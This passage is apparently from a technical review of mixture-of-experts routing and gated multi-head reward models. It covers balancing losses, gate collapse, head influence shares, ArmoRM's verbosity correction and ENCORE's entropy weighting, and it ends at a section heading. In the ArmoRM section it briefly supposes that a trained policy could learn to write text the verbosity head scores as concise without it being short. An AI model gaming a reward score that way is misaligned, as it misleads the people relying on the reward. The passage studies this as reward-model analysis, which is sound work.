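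Equal use doesn't always minimise this loss. Suppose two of three tokens choose expert A over expert B with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and the third chooses B with a weight of 0.99. The loss before multiplying by α is about 0.90, compared with 1 for equal use, because A has most of the selections while B has most of the weight.

### Large logits and selection biases

In 2022, Zoph and colleagues added another penalty, the router z-loss, to make router training more stable in large models. For each token, it squares the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a z-loss of 5.8, while logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 154, although the softmax weights are the same. Subtracting 2.41 from each of the first three logits brings the z-loss to zero without changing the weights. The z-loss therefore limits the size of the logits and does not directly affect how evenly the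 router uses the experts.

Lean Wang and colleagues removed the balancing gradient in 2024. Their method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts, but leaves it out of the weights that combine the selected experts' outputs. After each batch, the bias rises by a fixed step if the expert was underused and falls by the same step if it was overused. With a step of 0.001, an underused expert that scores 0.05 below an overused one catches up after 25 batches. The bias keeps growing while the expert is underused, so even an expert that receives no tokens is eventually selected again.

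The fixed step stays the same size however large the imbalance is. Hou and Yurtsever instead make the step proportional to the imbalance. They trained language models with 16 to 64 experts per layer and changed the data mixture halfway through. Their version restored balance more closely than either the auxiliary loss or the fixed-step bias, at similar perplexity.

It is less clear which method gives the best language model. Li, Rothermel and colleagues ran more than 2,000 pretraining runs and found that balancing settings mattered little within reasonable ranges, though they note that DeepSeek got better results by combining the bias with a weak auxiliary loss. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found the bias alone worse than the auxiliary loss in a model with 10.3 billion parameters. The average score on seven tasks was 0.643 with the bias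 and 0.663 with the auxiliary loss.

Selection biases have no direct use in a dense reward gate, because every head contributes and there is no selection to adjust. Adding the biases to the gate's logits before the softmax would shift each head's logit by a fixed amount across all prompts, changing the reward without regard to what annotators prefer.

### Two reasons to balance

*ReLibra* (2026), a system for training mixture-of-experts models with reinforcement learning, distinguishes between two aims of balancing in a language model, training every expert and spreading work evenly across hardware. According to the paper, pretraining uses balancing losses or biases to prevent undertrained experts, but reinforcement learning drops them because the experts have already formed. The software can still even out the hardware load, for example by copying busy experts onto more devices.

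Only the first aim applies to reward heads, since all of them run on every response. It matters only if the heads learn together with the gate, as in MiCRo and *PrefMoE*. With frozen heads like ArmoRM's, a balancing loss could still keep a head's weight high enough to recover quickly from a bad start. Apart from that, it would pull the gate away from the weights that best predict preferences.

### More similar router directions

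The auxiliary loss may also change what a router learns. Each router logit is the dot product of a token's internal vector and a learned vector for one expert. Under top-k routing, the task loss updates only the vectors of the selected experts. The auxiliary loss uses a softmax over all the experts, so it updates every expert's vector on every token.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, tested the effect by training two language models from the same starting point, one with selection biases and the other with the auxiliary loss. Each model had about a billion parameters and trained on about 50 billion tokens. Both had nine mixture layers, each with 64 routed experts and two shared ones, and selected six routed experts per token. The researchers then measured the average cosine similarity between the router vectors in three layers.

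| Layer | Selection biases | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Last | 0.13 | 0.57 |

On average, the auxiliary loss made the vectors nearly three times as similar. Ahrac and colleagues suggest that they all absorb the average direction of the tokens. But the model with the auxiliary loss also used the z-loss, which explains a shared direction more directly. The balancing gradients on one token's logits always sum to zero, as 0.594 and three times −0.198 do above. With plain gradient descent, they can't move the average of the router vectors. The z-loss gradient has the same sign for every expert, so it pushes all the vectors in the same direction. (Adam's rescaling can break the zero sum, so the auxiliary loss may have contributed too.)

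A shared component is also less harmful than it may appear from the similarities, because it adds the same amount to every logit and cancels in the softmax. On one held-out dataset, the model with the auxiliary loss had a perplexity of 20.54, 0.7% higher than the other model's 20.40. There is little reason to expect the same side effect in a dense reward gate, because the preference loss already updates every head's vector on every prompt.

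### Even use without specialisation

A router that assigns inputs at random uses all its experts equally, but its choices carry no information about the input. Li, Du and colleagues measured this gap between balance and specialisation in text classifiers with eight experts, four active on each token. They trained the experts on five mixtures of five to eight classification tasks, using two frozen language models and five random seeds. Their purity measure is the share of an expert's training signal, measured by gradient size, that comes from its main task.

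| Training objective | Accuracy (%) | Variance of expert load | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9 | 0.031 | 0.44 |
| With a load penalty | 75.6 | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| With a Switch-style auxiliary loss | 75.7 | 0.008 | 0.44 |
| With gradient-aligned routing | 77.0 | 0.015 | 0.56 |

The two balancing losses cut load variance by about 70% but left purity almost unchanged. Gradient-aligned routing, the researchers' own method, rewards the router for grouping examples that would change an expert's parameters in similar directions. It produced the most specialised experts and the highest accuracy, but used the experts less evenly than either balancing loss did.

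Balanced traffic doesn't guarantee that each expert is good at handling the tokens it receives. Teng and colleagues kept the usual auxiliary loss but gave more weight in training to experts with high losses. In their larger model, this raised the average task score from 0.663 to 0.677. When they deliberately sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3% smaller than with standard training.

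### Balance on each prompt or over a batch

The effect of a balancing loss on a reward gate depends on whether the loss applies to each prompt or to a batch of prompts. MiCRo's regulariser applies to each prompt, so it favours a uniform gate. A penalty on the weights averaged over a batch still allows the gate to be sharp on individual prompts.

*PrefMoE* balances over a batch. Its added loss is

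λ · ( (ḡ_1 − 1/K)² + … + (ḡ_K − 1/K)² ),

where ḡ_k is head k's average weight in the batch, K is 4 and λ is 0.01. The sum of squares is 0.75 when one head has all the weight, and zero for both a uniform gate and a sharp gate that uses the heads equally. It therefore discourages single-expert collapse but not uniform collapse. *PrefMoE*'s developers suspect that their gate drifts towards equal weights on tasks where annotators apply the same criteria. On one of these, opening a door, the robot succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% when trained with a single-expert reward model.

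The penalty is also small. With λ at 0.01, it cannot exceed 0.0075, while random guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69. *PrefMoE* reports collapse without the penalty but gives no figures for it. If such a weak penalty prevents collapse, the dominant expert probably had only a small advantage in predicting preferences, at least early in training.

Batch size determines how far batch balancing differs from balancing each prompt. If the B prompts in a batch are independent draws, the average value of *PrefMoE*'s sum of squares is

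(ḡ_1 − 1/K)² + … + (ḡ_K − 1/K)² + (1/B) · (Var(g_1) + … + Var(g_K)),

where ḡ_k is now the average over all the data. The last term penalises weights that vary from prompt to prompt, which is what a working gate should produce. For a sharp gate that uses four heads equally, this term is 0.75 at a batch size of 1, 0.047 at 16 and 0.003 at *PrefMoE*'s batch size of 256. A batch of one is simply balance on each prompt.

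Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, identify the same bias in language models. They replace the batch average with a running average over many batches and penalise weight on experts that this average shows to be overused. In a reward model, this would let a batch of mostly coding prompts rely on one head, as long as the gate used the other heads enough in other batches.

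### When safety prompts are rare

A running average reduces the error from small batches, but the target is still equal use. Suppose a reward model has heads for helpfulness, safety and honesty, and only 2% of its training prompts raise a safety concern. The gate gives the safety head all the weight on those prompts and splits the weight equally between the other two heads on the rest. The average weights are then 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The normalised batch entropy is 0.71, so a balancing loss penalises the gate even though it routes every prompt correctly.

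To reach equal use, the gate would have to give the safety head an average weight of 0.32 on prompts unrelated to safety. If the heads are frozen and have fixed meanings, as in ArmoRM, the safety score would then make up about a third of the weight in scoring a coding answer. If the heads are still learning, the safety head would train mostly on prompts unrelated to safety and might come to measure something else.

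A target of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 would fit this dataset better, but a developer would need to know these proportions in advance. Small batches would still be a problem, because 72% of batches of 16 would contain no safety prompts. The target also doesn't determine which prompts should get the weight, so a gate that gives the safety head 0.02 on every prompt meets it exactly.

With learned heads, an equal-use target favours groups of prompts that each make up about 1/K of the data. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained 20 heads on preference-700K with a target of equal use across each batch, or 5% per head. A language model described three of these heads as responding to harmful or illegal requests, and the gate weights of two of those three correlated at 0.96 across prompts. Three heads on personal advice, opinions and lists of suggestions overlapped almost as much. Splitting a common type of prompt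 between several heads is one way to meet the target.

Using more heads lowers each head's equal share, to 2% for 50 heads, which leaves room for rarer types of prompt. But when Wang, Mu and colleagues increased the number of heads from 10 to 50, the heads' advantage on the prompts that favoured them fell steadily, possibly because each head had less data to learn from. They ran this comparison with only one seed.

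### Sparsity, balance and diversity

The regularised mixture that Wang, Mu and colleagues compared with MiCRo adds three terms to the mixture loss:

λ_s · (per-prompt entropy) − λ_b · (batch entropy) + λ_d · (average squared correlation between heads' margins).

These are the sparsity, balance and diversity terms, and their usual coefficients were 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0.

If λ_s and λ_b are equal, the first two terms reward a larger gap between batch entropy and per-prompt entropy, which measures how much the prompt determines the weights. The next table gives the two terms' combined contribution to the loss for ideal versions of the three routing patterns, and training favours lower values.

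| λ_s | λ_b | Healthy routing | Single-expert collapse | Uniform collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither term is enough alone, for the same reason that neither entropy is. Using both makes healthy routing the best of the three, but training still has to reach it from nearly equal weights. Near that starting point, the reward for weights that differ between prompts is proportional to λ_s, and the reward for shifting towards the same head on every prompt is proportional to λ_s − λ_b. If λ_s is larger than λ_b, the two terms therefore also push training towards single-expert collapse early on.

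Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, use a similar combination in language models. One term favours sharp weights on each token, and a standard auxiliary loss balances the experts. They warn that the sharpening term could cause collapse on its own. They also spread tokens across groups of experts to even out the hardware load, which a reward model doesn't need.

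### All 27 combinations

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested three values of each coefficient on the Reddit preference data (SHP), with five heads and one random seed. The table gives the routing pattern, judged by the two entropies, and the accuracy in percent.

| λ_s | λ_b | λ_d = 0 | λ_d = 1 | λ_d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Uniform, 70.67 | Single, 70.70 | Single, 71.10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Uniform, 71.17 | Uniform, 71.54 | Uniform, 71.49 |
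| 0 | 1.0 | Uniform, 71.24 | Uniform, 70.79 | Uniform, 71.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Single, 70.24 | Single, 71.44 | Single, 71.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Healthy, 71.39 | Healthy, 68.55 | Healthy, 69.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Healthy, 71.40 | Healthy, 66.96 | Healthy, 69.45 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Single, 70.52 | Single, 70.64 | Single, 70.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Healthy, 70.31 | Single, 70.05 | Single, 70.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Healthy, 71.17 | Healthy, 69.31 | Healthy, 66.15 |

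Seven settings ended with uniform weights, ten with a single expert and ten with healthy routing. Per-prompt and batch entropy were both at least 0.99 in the uniform settings and both below 0.17 in the single-expert ones. In the healthy settings, per-prompt entropy was at most 0.33 and batch entropy was at least 0.91.

Training with only the sparsity term always gave a single expert, while training with only the balance term always gave uniform weights. With both terms, all nine settings where λ_b was at least as large as λ_s were healthy. Failures occurred only when λ_s was twice λ_b, as expected from the early push towards one head.

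Adding only the diversity term also made the gate concentrate on a single expert. Without any added terms, the heads' margins had a correlation of 0.56 and the gate stayed uniform. The gate probably concentrated on one head because making the heads differ left that head better than the rest on most prompts.

Healthy entropies didn't guarantee useful routing. In the four healthy settings without the diversity term, the correlation between heads' margins was 0.75 to 0.78, higher than in the plain mixture. The gate sent prompts to different heads, but the heads had learned similar rewards, perhaps because one reward fits most of these prompts. On their assigned categories, heads were on average at most 0.4 points better than the other heads. Only the six healthy settings with the diversity term also had distinct heads, with correlations below 0.08 and an advantage of 3.3 to 5.8 points.

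### Accuracy does not reveal collapse

Accuracy was 70.1% to 71.9% in the 17 collapsed settings and 66.2% to 71.4% in the healthy ones. A developer who chose the most accurate setting would have picked a collapsed one, with a uniform gate. The collapsed scores are unsurprising, since a collapsed model amounts to one linear head, and a single head trained with the same seed scored 70.5%.

Li, Du and colleagues saw something similar in a text classifier that allowed only one expert per example. Without a balancing loss or gradient alignment, routing collapsed onto one expert in 17 of 25 runs. Gradient-aligned routing collapsed in one run, but its average accuracy was only 1.1 points higher.

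Purity, the share of each head's top-weighted prompts that belong to its assigned category, can also mislead because it does not measure how large the weights are. The highest purity in the grid, 92%, came from a collapsed setting (λ_s = 1.0, λ_b = 0.5, λ_d = 2). Its batch entropy of 0.17 is about what five heads would have if one had 95% of the weight.

Each setting was run with only one seed, so the accuracies are limited evidence. The plain mixture scored 2.2 points lower here than its three-run average in the main experiment, a larger gap than the spread among all the collapsed settings. With 1,497 test comparisons, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The routing patterns are more convincing because they are extreme and recur across neighbouring settings, although another seed might change the routing in the three settings where λ_s is twice λ_b.

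### The cost of distinct heads

The six healthy settings with distinct heads averaged 68.3%, compared with 71.1% for the four with redundant heads. The diversity term doesn't seem to reduce accuracy by itself, since the four settings that used it with uniform weights averaged 71.4%. Accuracy drops when the gate relies on one distinct head at a time, because the other heads can't correct that head's errors.

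The diversity term measures correlation around each head's average margin, so it doesn't directly penalise accuracy. Two heads can both favour the preferred response on average and still have a correlation of zero. But their correlation can't be zero if they also agree on which comparisons are clear and which are close. If one response is much better for most purposes, every good head should give it a large margin, and the diversity term discourages this.

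Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to imperfect routing. With all three terms at their usual values, one head was the most accurate of the five on academic, professional and fiction prompts, which make up 83% of the test set, but it got only 25% of the total weight. The balance term makes such a mismatch hard to avoid, because it rewards equal use even when one head is best on most prompts.

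But better routing between the four categories wouldn't have recovered the lost accuracy. Sending every category to its most accurate head would have given 68.9%, less than both the actual gate (69.6%) and the single head (70.5%). A gate that distinguished prompts within each category might do better, but at least part of the loss seems to come from the heads themselves.

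## Why a head's weight is not its influence

One head can dominate the reward even when the gate sends different kinds of prompt to different heads and both entropies are healthy. Each head contributes its weight times its margin, g_k D_k, to the total margin, but the entropies measure only the weights. A head whose margins are ten times as large as another's contributes as much with a tenth of the weight.

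### Influence share

The influence share of head k is

Cov(g_k D_k, m) / Var(m),

where m is the total margin and both terms cover many pairs of responses. The heads' contributions add up to m, so their shares add up to 1. The order of the two responses in each pair should be random. If the preferred response always came first, a head that favoured it by exactly one point every time would have no variance and a share of zero, although it might decide most comparisons.

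Suppose two independent heads each have a weight of 0.5, and their margins have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Their weighted contributions then have standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.25, or variances of 2.25 and 0.0625, so the first head has 97% of the influence and the second has 3%. Equal influence would require weights of 0.14 and 0.86.

The table gives an invented example for a dangerous request, again with independent heads.

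| Head | Gate weight | Spread of margins | Spread of contributions | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Safety | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 18% |
| Honesty | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.1% |

The gate gives safety most of the weight, as it should, but helpfulness causes most of the variation in the reward. Sharper weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 would help by raising safety's share to 90%.

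Correlation between heads also changes their shares. If the two heads in the first example had a correlation of 0.6, the smaller one's share would rise from 3% to 10%, mostly because it moves with the larger one. With a correlation of −0.6, its share would be −9% because it would mainly offset the larger one.

If the heads train along with the gate, their scores can take any scale, so the weights alone mean little. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with margins of 3 and 0.5 give the same total as weights of 0.86 and 0.14 with margins of 1.75 each. Two models could therefore give every response the same reward, with the same influence shares, even though one gate looks uniform and the other concentrated.

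### Equal ranges, unequal spreads

Putting all the ratings on one scale doesn't make them vary equally. ArmoRM's training ratings all run from 0 to 1, but Wang and colleagues coded safety as either 0 or 1, while UltraFeedback's ratings run from 1 to 10 before rescaling. A yes-or-no label that splits evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 in equal numbers have a standard deviation of 0.09 after rescaling. The heads predict these ratings imperfectly, so their scores vary less than the ratings do, but some heads' scores are still likely to vary more than others'.

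The spread of a head's scores also depends on the prompt. Nearly every response to a coding question is safe, so the safety head's margins are close to zero and even a weight of 0.3 gives it little influence. But its margin can be large when a user asks for help with a weapon. With equal weights on all 19 heads, a safety margin of 0.9 cancels margins of −0.05 on the other 18. The weight of about 5% that a uniform gate gives to safety may therefore matter more than it seems to, and a developer has to measure influence separately for each kind of prompt.

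Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse the same problem in policies trained on the plain sum of several reward functions, with no gate. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt. It gives each response an advantage, which is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

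(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i),

where σ_i is the reward's standard deviation, X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. Multiplying this by σ_i/σ gives the influence share. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the shares are 4% and 96%. The larger reward can also dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out, so it affects the size of the policy's updates as well as their direction.

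Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. For a 3B Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and it scored 0.99 for readability. A language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. The two other base models also lost accuracy, but the judge preferred their translations after training. Readability may have been easier to improve, but accuracy did not fall when the researchers divided each reward by its own spread before adding them, which suggests that spread mattered.

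### Training on one combination and scoring with another

The loss used in training can leave the heads' scales almost unconstrained. Wang, Mu and colleagues train their mixtures with the mixture loss, which averages the heads' probabilities, but score responses with the weighted sum. The two can disagree about which response is better. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and margins of +5 and −1. The mixture's probability for the first response is

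0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.49,

so it slightly favours the second. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, so the reward model ranks the first response higher.

If the first head's margin grows from 5 to 10, the mixture's probability rises by only 0.002, but the weighted sum rises from 0.8 to 2.3. If the annotator had chosen the second response, the larger margin would add about 0.004 to the mixture loss and 1.2 to the pooled-score loss. Training on the mixture loss therefore does little to stop an already confident head from becoming much more influential, even when that head is wrong.

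Training also does little to keep a head's margins reasonable on prompts where the head has little weight, because a head with a weight of 0.02 can't move the mixture's probability by more than 0.02. But in the weighted sum of margins, a margin of −50 at that weight contributes −1, which outweighs the +0.98 from a head with a weight of 0.98 and a margin of +1.

Scoring with the mixture instead isn't straightforward, because a policy needs a score for each response and the mixture gives only probabilities for pairs. These can form a cycle. Suppose three equally weighted heads score responses A, B and C as follows:

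| Head | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Under the mixture, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 0.59. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The weighted sum gives all three responses a score of zero.

The mixture and the sum can rank a pair differently only if the heads disagree and at least one margin is large enough for the sigmoid σ to flatten out. When every head favours the same response, both methods choose it. The two methods therefore rarely disagree when heads are redundant, but a diversity term that makes the heads differ increases the number of pairs on which the methods can disagree.

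### ArmoRM's correction for verbosity

Correlated heads can also give a quality influence that the gate cannot remove. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. With fixed weights, the covariance between the total score and verbosity is the weighted average of the heads' covariances with verbosity. If these are all positive, no non-negative weights can bring the average to zero. Giving the verbosity head no weight removes only its own contribution and leaves the preference for long answers in the helpfulness, correctness and other scores.

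Their solution is to correct each head before the gate weights it:

r_k′ = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity.

λ_k is chosen so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Spearman's correlation compares how two scores rank the responses. With Pearson correlation, λ_k would be the correlation between the head's uncorrected score and the verbosity score, multiplied by the ratio of the head's standard deviation to the verbosity score's. For example, if that correlation were 0.6 and the two scores had the same standard deviation, λ_k would be 0.6.

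By this formula, the verbosity head has a λ of 1 and cancels itself out, so its own gate weight no longer matters. The head still affects the reward, because the final coefficient on verbosity is minus the sum of g_k λ_k over the other 18 heads. This coefficient is −0.109 in the synonyms example that Wang and colleagues publish with the model. A response whose predicted verbosity is 0.1 higher loses about 0.011 from its total score there, while typical margins in ArmoRM are between 0.02 and 0.10.

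The correction works only if the relationship between quality scores and verbosity stays the same. Suppose a head's score rises by 0.6 for each unit of verbosity on the reference dataset, so λ_k is about 0.6. If the slope is 0.9 on a policy's responses, the corrected head still rewards verbosity, with a slope of 0.3. If the slope is 0.2, the corrected head penalises verbosity, with a slope of −0.4. Reinforcement learning makes such a change likely because it makes the policy's responses less like those in the dataset.

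A single λ_k for all prompts can also fail on the reference dataset. If a head favours long answers to requests for essays but not to yes-or-no questions, an average correction will be too weak for the essays and too strong for the yes-or-no questions. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, while the reward is used to rank responses to the same prompt. If difficult questions tend to get long but poor answers, pooling can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. Even if every corrected head has a rank correlation of zero with verbosity, their weighted sum may not, because rank correlations don't add up the way covariances do.

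The verbosity score predicts HelpSteer's human ratings of verbosity and doesn't count words, so a policy might learn to write text that scores as concise without being short. A detailed answer can also deserve its higher helpfulness score, but the correction sets the correlation to zero, which treats all of the link between detail and quality as bias.

### Weighting heads by the entropy of their ratings

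A head can also have more influence than its accuracy justifies. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of unreliable heads without training a gate. Its reward model has ten heads, one for each safety rule, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated responses from 0 to 1 on each rule, using about 70,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

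For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over many values. This differs from the entropy used earlier to diagnose a gate, which measures the spread of weights over heads. They then compared each rule's entropy with its accuracy, meaning how often it gave the preferred response the higher rating. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. Each figure rests on only ten rules, but the pattern recurred in the extended version of *ENCORE* (2025). There, the correlation was −0.94 for a smaller rating model on 170,000 examples and −0.89 with 20 rules.

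ENCORE's weights are

w_k ∝ exp(−H_k / τ),

where H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings and τ is 2. The weights are the same for every prompt and fairly even. If ratings could take 11 values, the largest possible entropy would be 2.4, so no head could have more than about 3.3 times the weight of another.

The next table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench with a Llama-3.1 8B backbone. "Do Not Answer" contains questions a model should refuse, and "should respond" contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The overall score also covers three easier tasks.

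| How the ten heads combine | Do Not Answer | Should respond | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Learned gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Average of the five lowest-entropy rules | 90.4 | 68.8 | 87.3 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

About three quarters of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights comes from "Do Not Answer", where it got 17 more of the 136 comparisons right. Nearly all the rest comes from "should respond", where it got 5 more of the 250 right. The learned gate, which follows ArmoRM's design, beat equal weights by only four comparisons out of 740.

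A second experiment, with FsfairX as the backbone, is hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues report an overall score of 83.1 for ENCORE and 77.7 for equal weights. But ENCORE's five task scores are identical to those that gave the five-rule average an overall score of 87.3 on the first backbone, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The theoretical argument for ENCORE is weaker than the measured correlation. The theorem correctly shows that a rule that doesn't rate better responses higher produces almost no average gradient, so its weight stays near zero if it starts there. But the proof in the extended version of *ENCORE* assumes that a rule with maximum entropy rates responses at random. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and still rate the preferred response higher every time. Conversely, a rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy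 and the largest weight, although it couldn't rank anything. *ENCORE* considers constant ratings unlikely from a capable model, and they would do little harm because a constant head has no influence at any weight.

The correlation may hold only for safety rules. The extended version singles out the rule on violence as having especially high entropy. That rule's rating instruction is that the response should condemn violence. Many responses have nothing to do with violence, so the rating model may have had no consistent way to score them. For an objective such as helpfulness, widely spread ratings could reflect real differences between responses.

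ENCORE may also work partly by correcting unequal scales. Heads with high-entropy ratings often have a large standard deviation, which gives them more influence under equal weights, and ENCORE reduces that influence by giving them less weight. Entropy and standard deviation don't always rise together, because a yes-or-no rating has low entropy but a wide spread. Giving every head the same standard deviation before applying the entropy weights would separate the effect of correcting scale from the effect of penalizing entropy.

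### Setting a weight by hand

A more direct way to test a head's influence is to change its weight and count how many rankings change. Wang, Mu and colleagues did this with ten-head mixtures trained on RPR, the dataset in which the preferred response depends on the attribute. Each training prompt described the desired attribute, such as clarity or scientific rigour. They removed the description for the test, so that only the change in weights could steer the model towards that attribute.

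For each of 17 attributes, they looked at the 100 validation examples on which each head had its highest weights, and chose the head whose examples most often involved that attribute. They removed this head and recorded which comparisons the remaining heads ranked correctly. They then restored it at weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, scaling the other weights to fit. The desired flip rate is the share of comparisons ranked wrongly without the head that became right when it was restored, and the undesired flip rate is the share ranked correctly without it that became wrong.

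In the mixture with sparsity, balance and diversity terms, the desired flip rate exceeded 60% when the chosen head had all the weight. Averaged over the four weights, the desired rate was 4.2 points above the strongest baseline, while the undesired flip rate stayed low. The mixture without these terms was much harder to steer, and MiCRo fell in between. Randomly chosen heads also changed many rankings in the regularised mixture, so part of the effect came from having distinct heads, whether or not the gate had identified the right one.

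A simple condition determines when a flip occurs. If the other heads together have a margin of −M on a comparison and the chosen head has a margin of D, a weight of w corrects the ranking when

D / M > (1 − w) / w.

At a weight of 0.25, the head's margin must be more than three times the others' combined margin. At 0.5 it must be larger than theirs, and at 0.75 it must be more than a third as large. At 1 any positive margin is enough, so the result of over 60% means that the chosen head, on its own, was right on more than 60% of the comparisons that the others got wrong.

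The condition also means that a desired flip, once made, remains at every higher weight, so in any model the desired flip rate cannot fall as the weight rises. Wang, Mu and colleagues treat the steady rise as a sign that the intervention is predictable, but the comparison with other models and with random heads is better evidence. The test also measures a head's effect at weights set by hand, and a head that passes may have almost no influence at the weights the gate normally gives it.

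### Contribution contrast

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measures a head's influence at the gate's own weights with contribution contrast, the absolute value of g_k D_k for a given pair of responses. To work out what a head rewards, the researchers take the ten validation pairs on which it has its largest contributions and ask a language model to describe the pattern. Their earlier method used the prompts with the highest gate weights, which show the topics a head handles but not what it prefers in a response. Examples chosen by contribution gave descriptions such as "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies".

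They tested whether such examples reflect a head's role by taking each head's top pairs, from the top 1% to the top 10%, and comparing the head with the full model on those pairs. The table gives results for 20-head mixtures on the Reddit data. The sparsity, balance and diversity terms apply to gate weights in the first mixture and to contributions in the second.

| Mixture | How they chose the pairs | Head and full model agree (%) | Removing the head changes the winner (%) | Head's accuracy (%) |
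|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms on gate weights | Highest gate weight | 57.6 | 1.3 | 51.2 |
| Terms on contributions | Highest gate weight | 77.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Terms on contributions | Largest margin | 85.6 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
| Terms on contributions | Largest contribution | 93.4 | 7.9 | 78.9 |

The first row is the clearest evidence from reward models that a head's weight and influence can differ. Even on the pairs where a head had its highest weights, it agreed with the full model only slightly more often than chance, and removing it changed the winner in about one case in 80. The full model can disagree with a head weighted 0.9 only if the other heads' weighted average margin is more than nine times as large and in the opposite direction. So either the highest weights were well below 0.9, or some heads with small weights had very large margins. The mixture loss, which these models also use,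 does little to prevent such large margins in low-weight heads.

Applying the sparsity and balance terms to contributions addresses this, because a head can no longer appear inactive simply by having a low weight. The method divides each head's contribution by the total for all heads and calculates both terms from the resulting shares. In the first example of this section, the scaled entropy is 1.00 for the weights but only 0.59 for typical contributions of 1.5 and 0.25. With this change, accuracy over five runs fell slightly, from 70.4% to 68.6% on Reddit and from 84.4% to 83.6% on preference-700K.

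The high agreement in the last row comes partly from how the researchers chose the pairs. A head's contribution is part of the total margin, so choosing pairs where the contribution is large makes it more likely to have the same sign as the margin. In the removal test, which avoids this problem, contribution was no better than gate weight at finding the pairs a head decides. Even a head's largest contributions changed the winner only about 8% of the time, because the other heads usually favoured the same response.

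Removal has the opposite weakness when heads are redundant, because it understates their influence. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a mixture with none of the three added terms, its heads agreed with the full model on 99.8% of their top pairs, but removing one changed the winner on only 0.02%. If 20 identical heads have equal weights, removing any one of them changes nothing, even though each has an influence share of 5% and together they determine the whole reward. If removing a head almost never changes the winner, the head may have no influence, or other heads may duplicate it. Distinguishing these cases requires the correlation between the heads' margins.

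## What a collapsed gate does to the trained policy

A bad gate weight produces a wrong ranking on a fixed set of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, it also changes which responses the policy writes, and the same weight then scores those responses in the next round of training.

### One dangerous request

The exact solution of KL-penalised training weights each response's starting probability by exp(R / η), where R is the gated reward and η is the penalty strength. Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and the policy starts with two equally likely responses. Complying scores +1 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, while refusing scores −0.5 on helpfulness and +1 on safety. The table shows the result of training with η = 0.5.

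| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Reward for complying | Reward for refusing | Chance of complying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | −1.70 | 0.85 | 0.6% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 95% |

With equal weights, the reward favours refusing because the safety head's margin is twice the helpfulness head's, but the policy still complies almost one time in five. Moving a tenth of the weight from safety to helpfulness multiplies the odds of complying by about 2.5, or by 90 at η = 0.1.

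The effect also depends on the starting policy. If earlier safety training has cut the chance of complying to 1%, a gate stuck on helpfulness raises it to only 17% at η = 0.5, but to almost 100% at η = 0.1.

### What each kind of collapse leaves out

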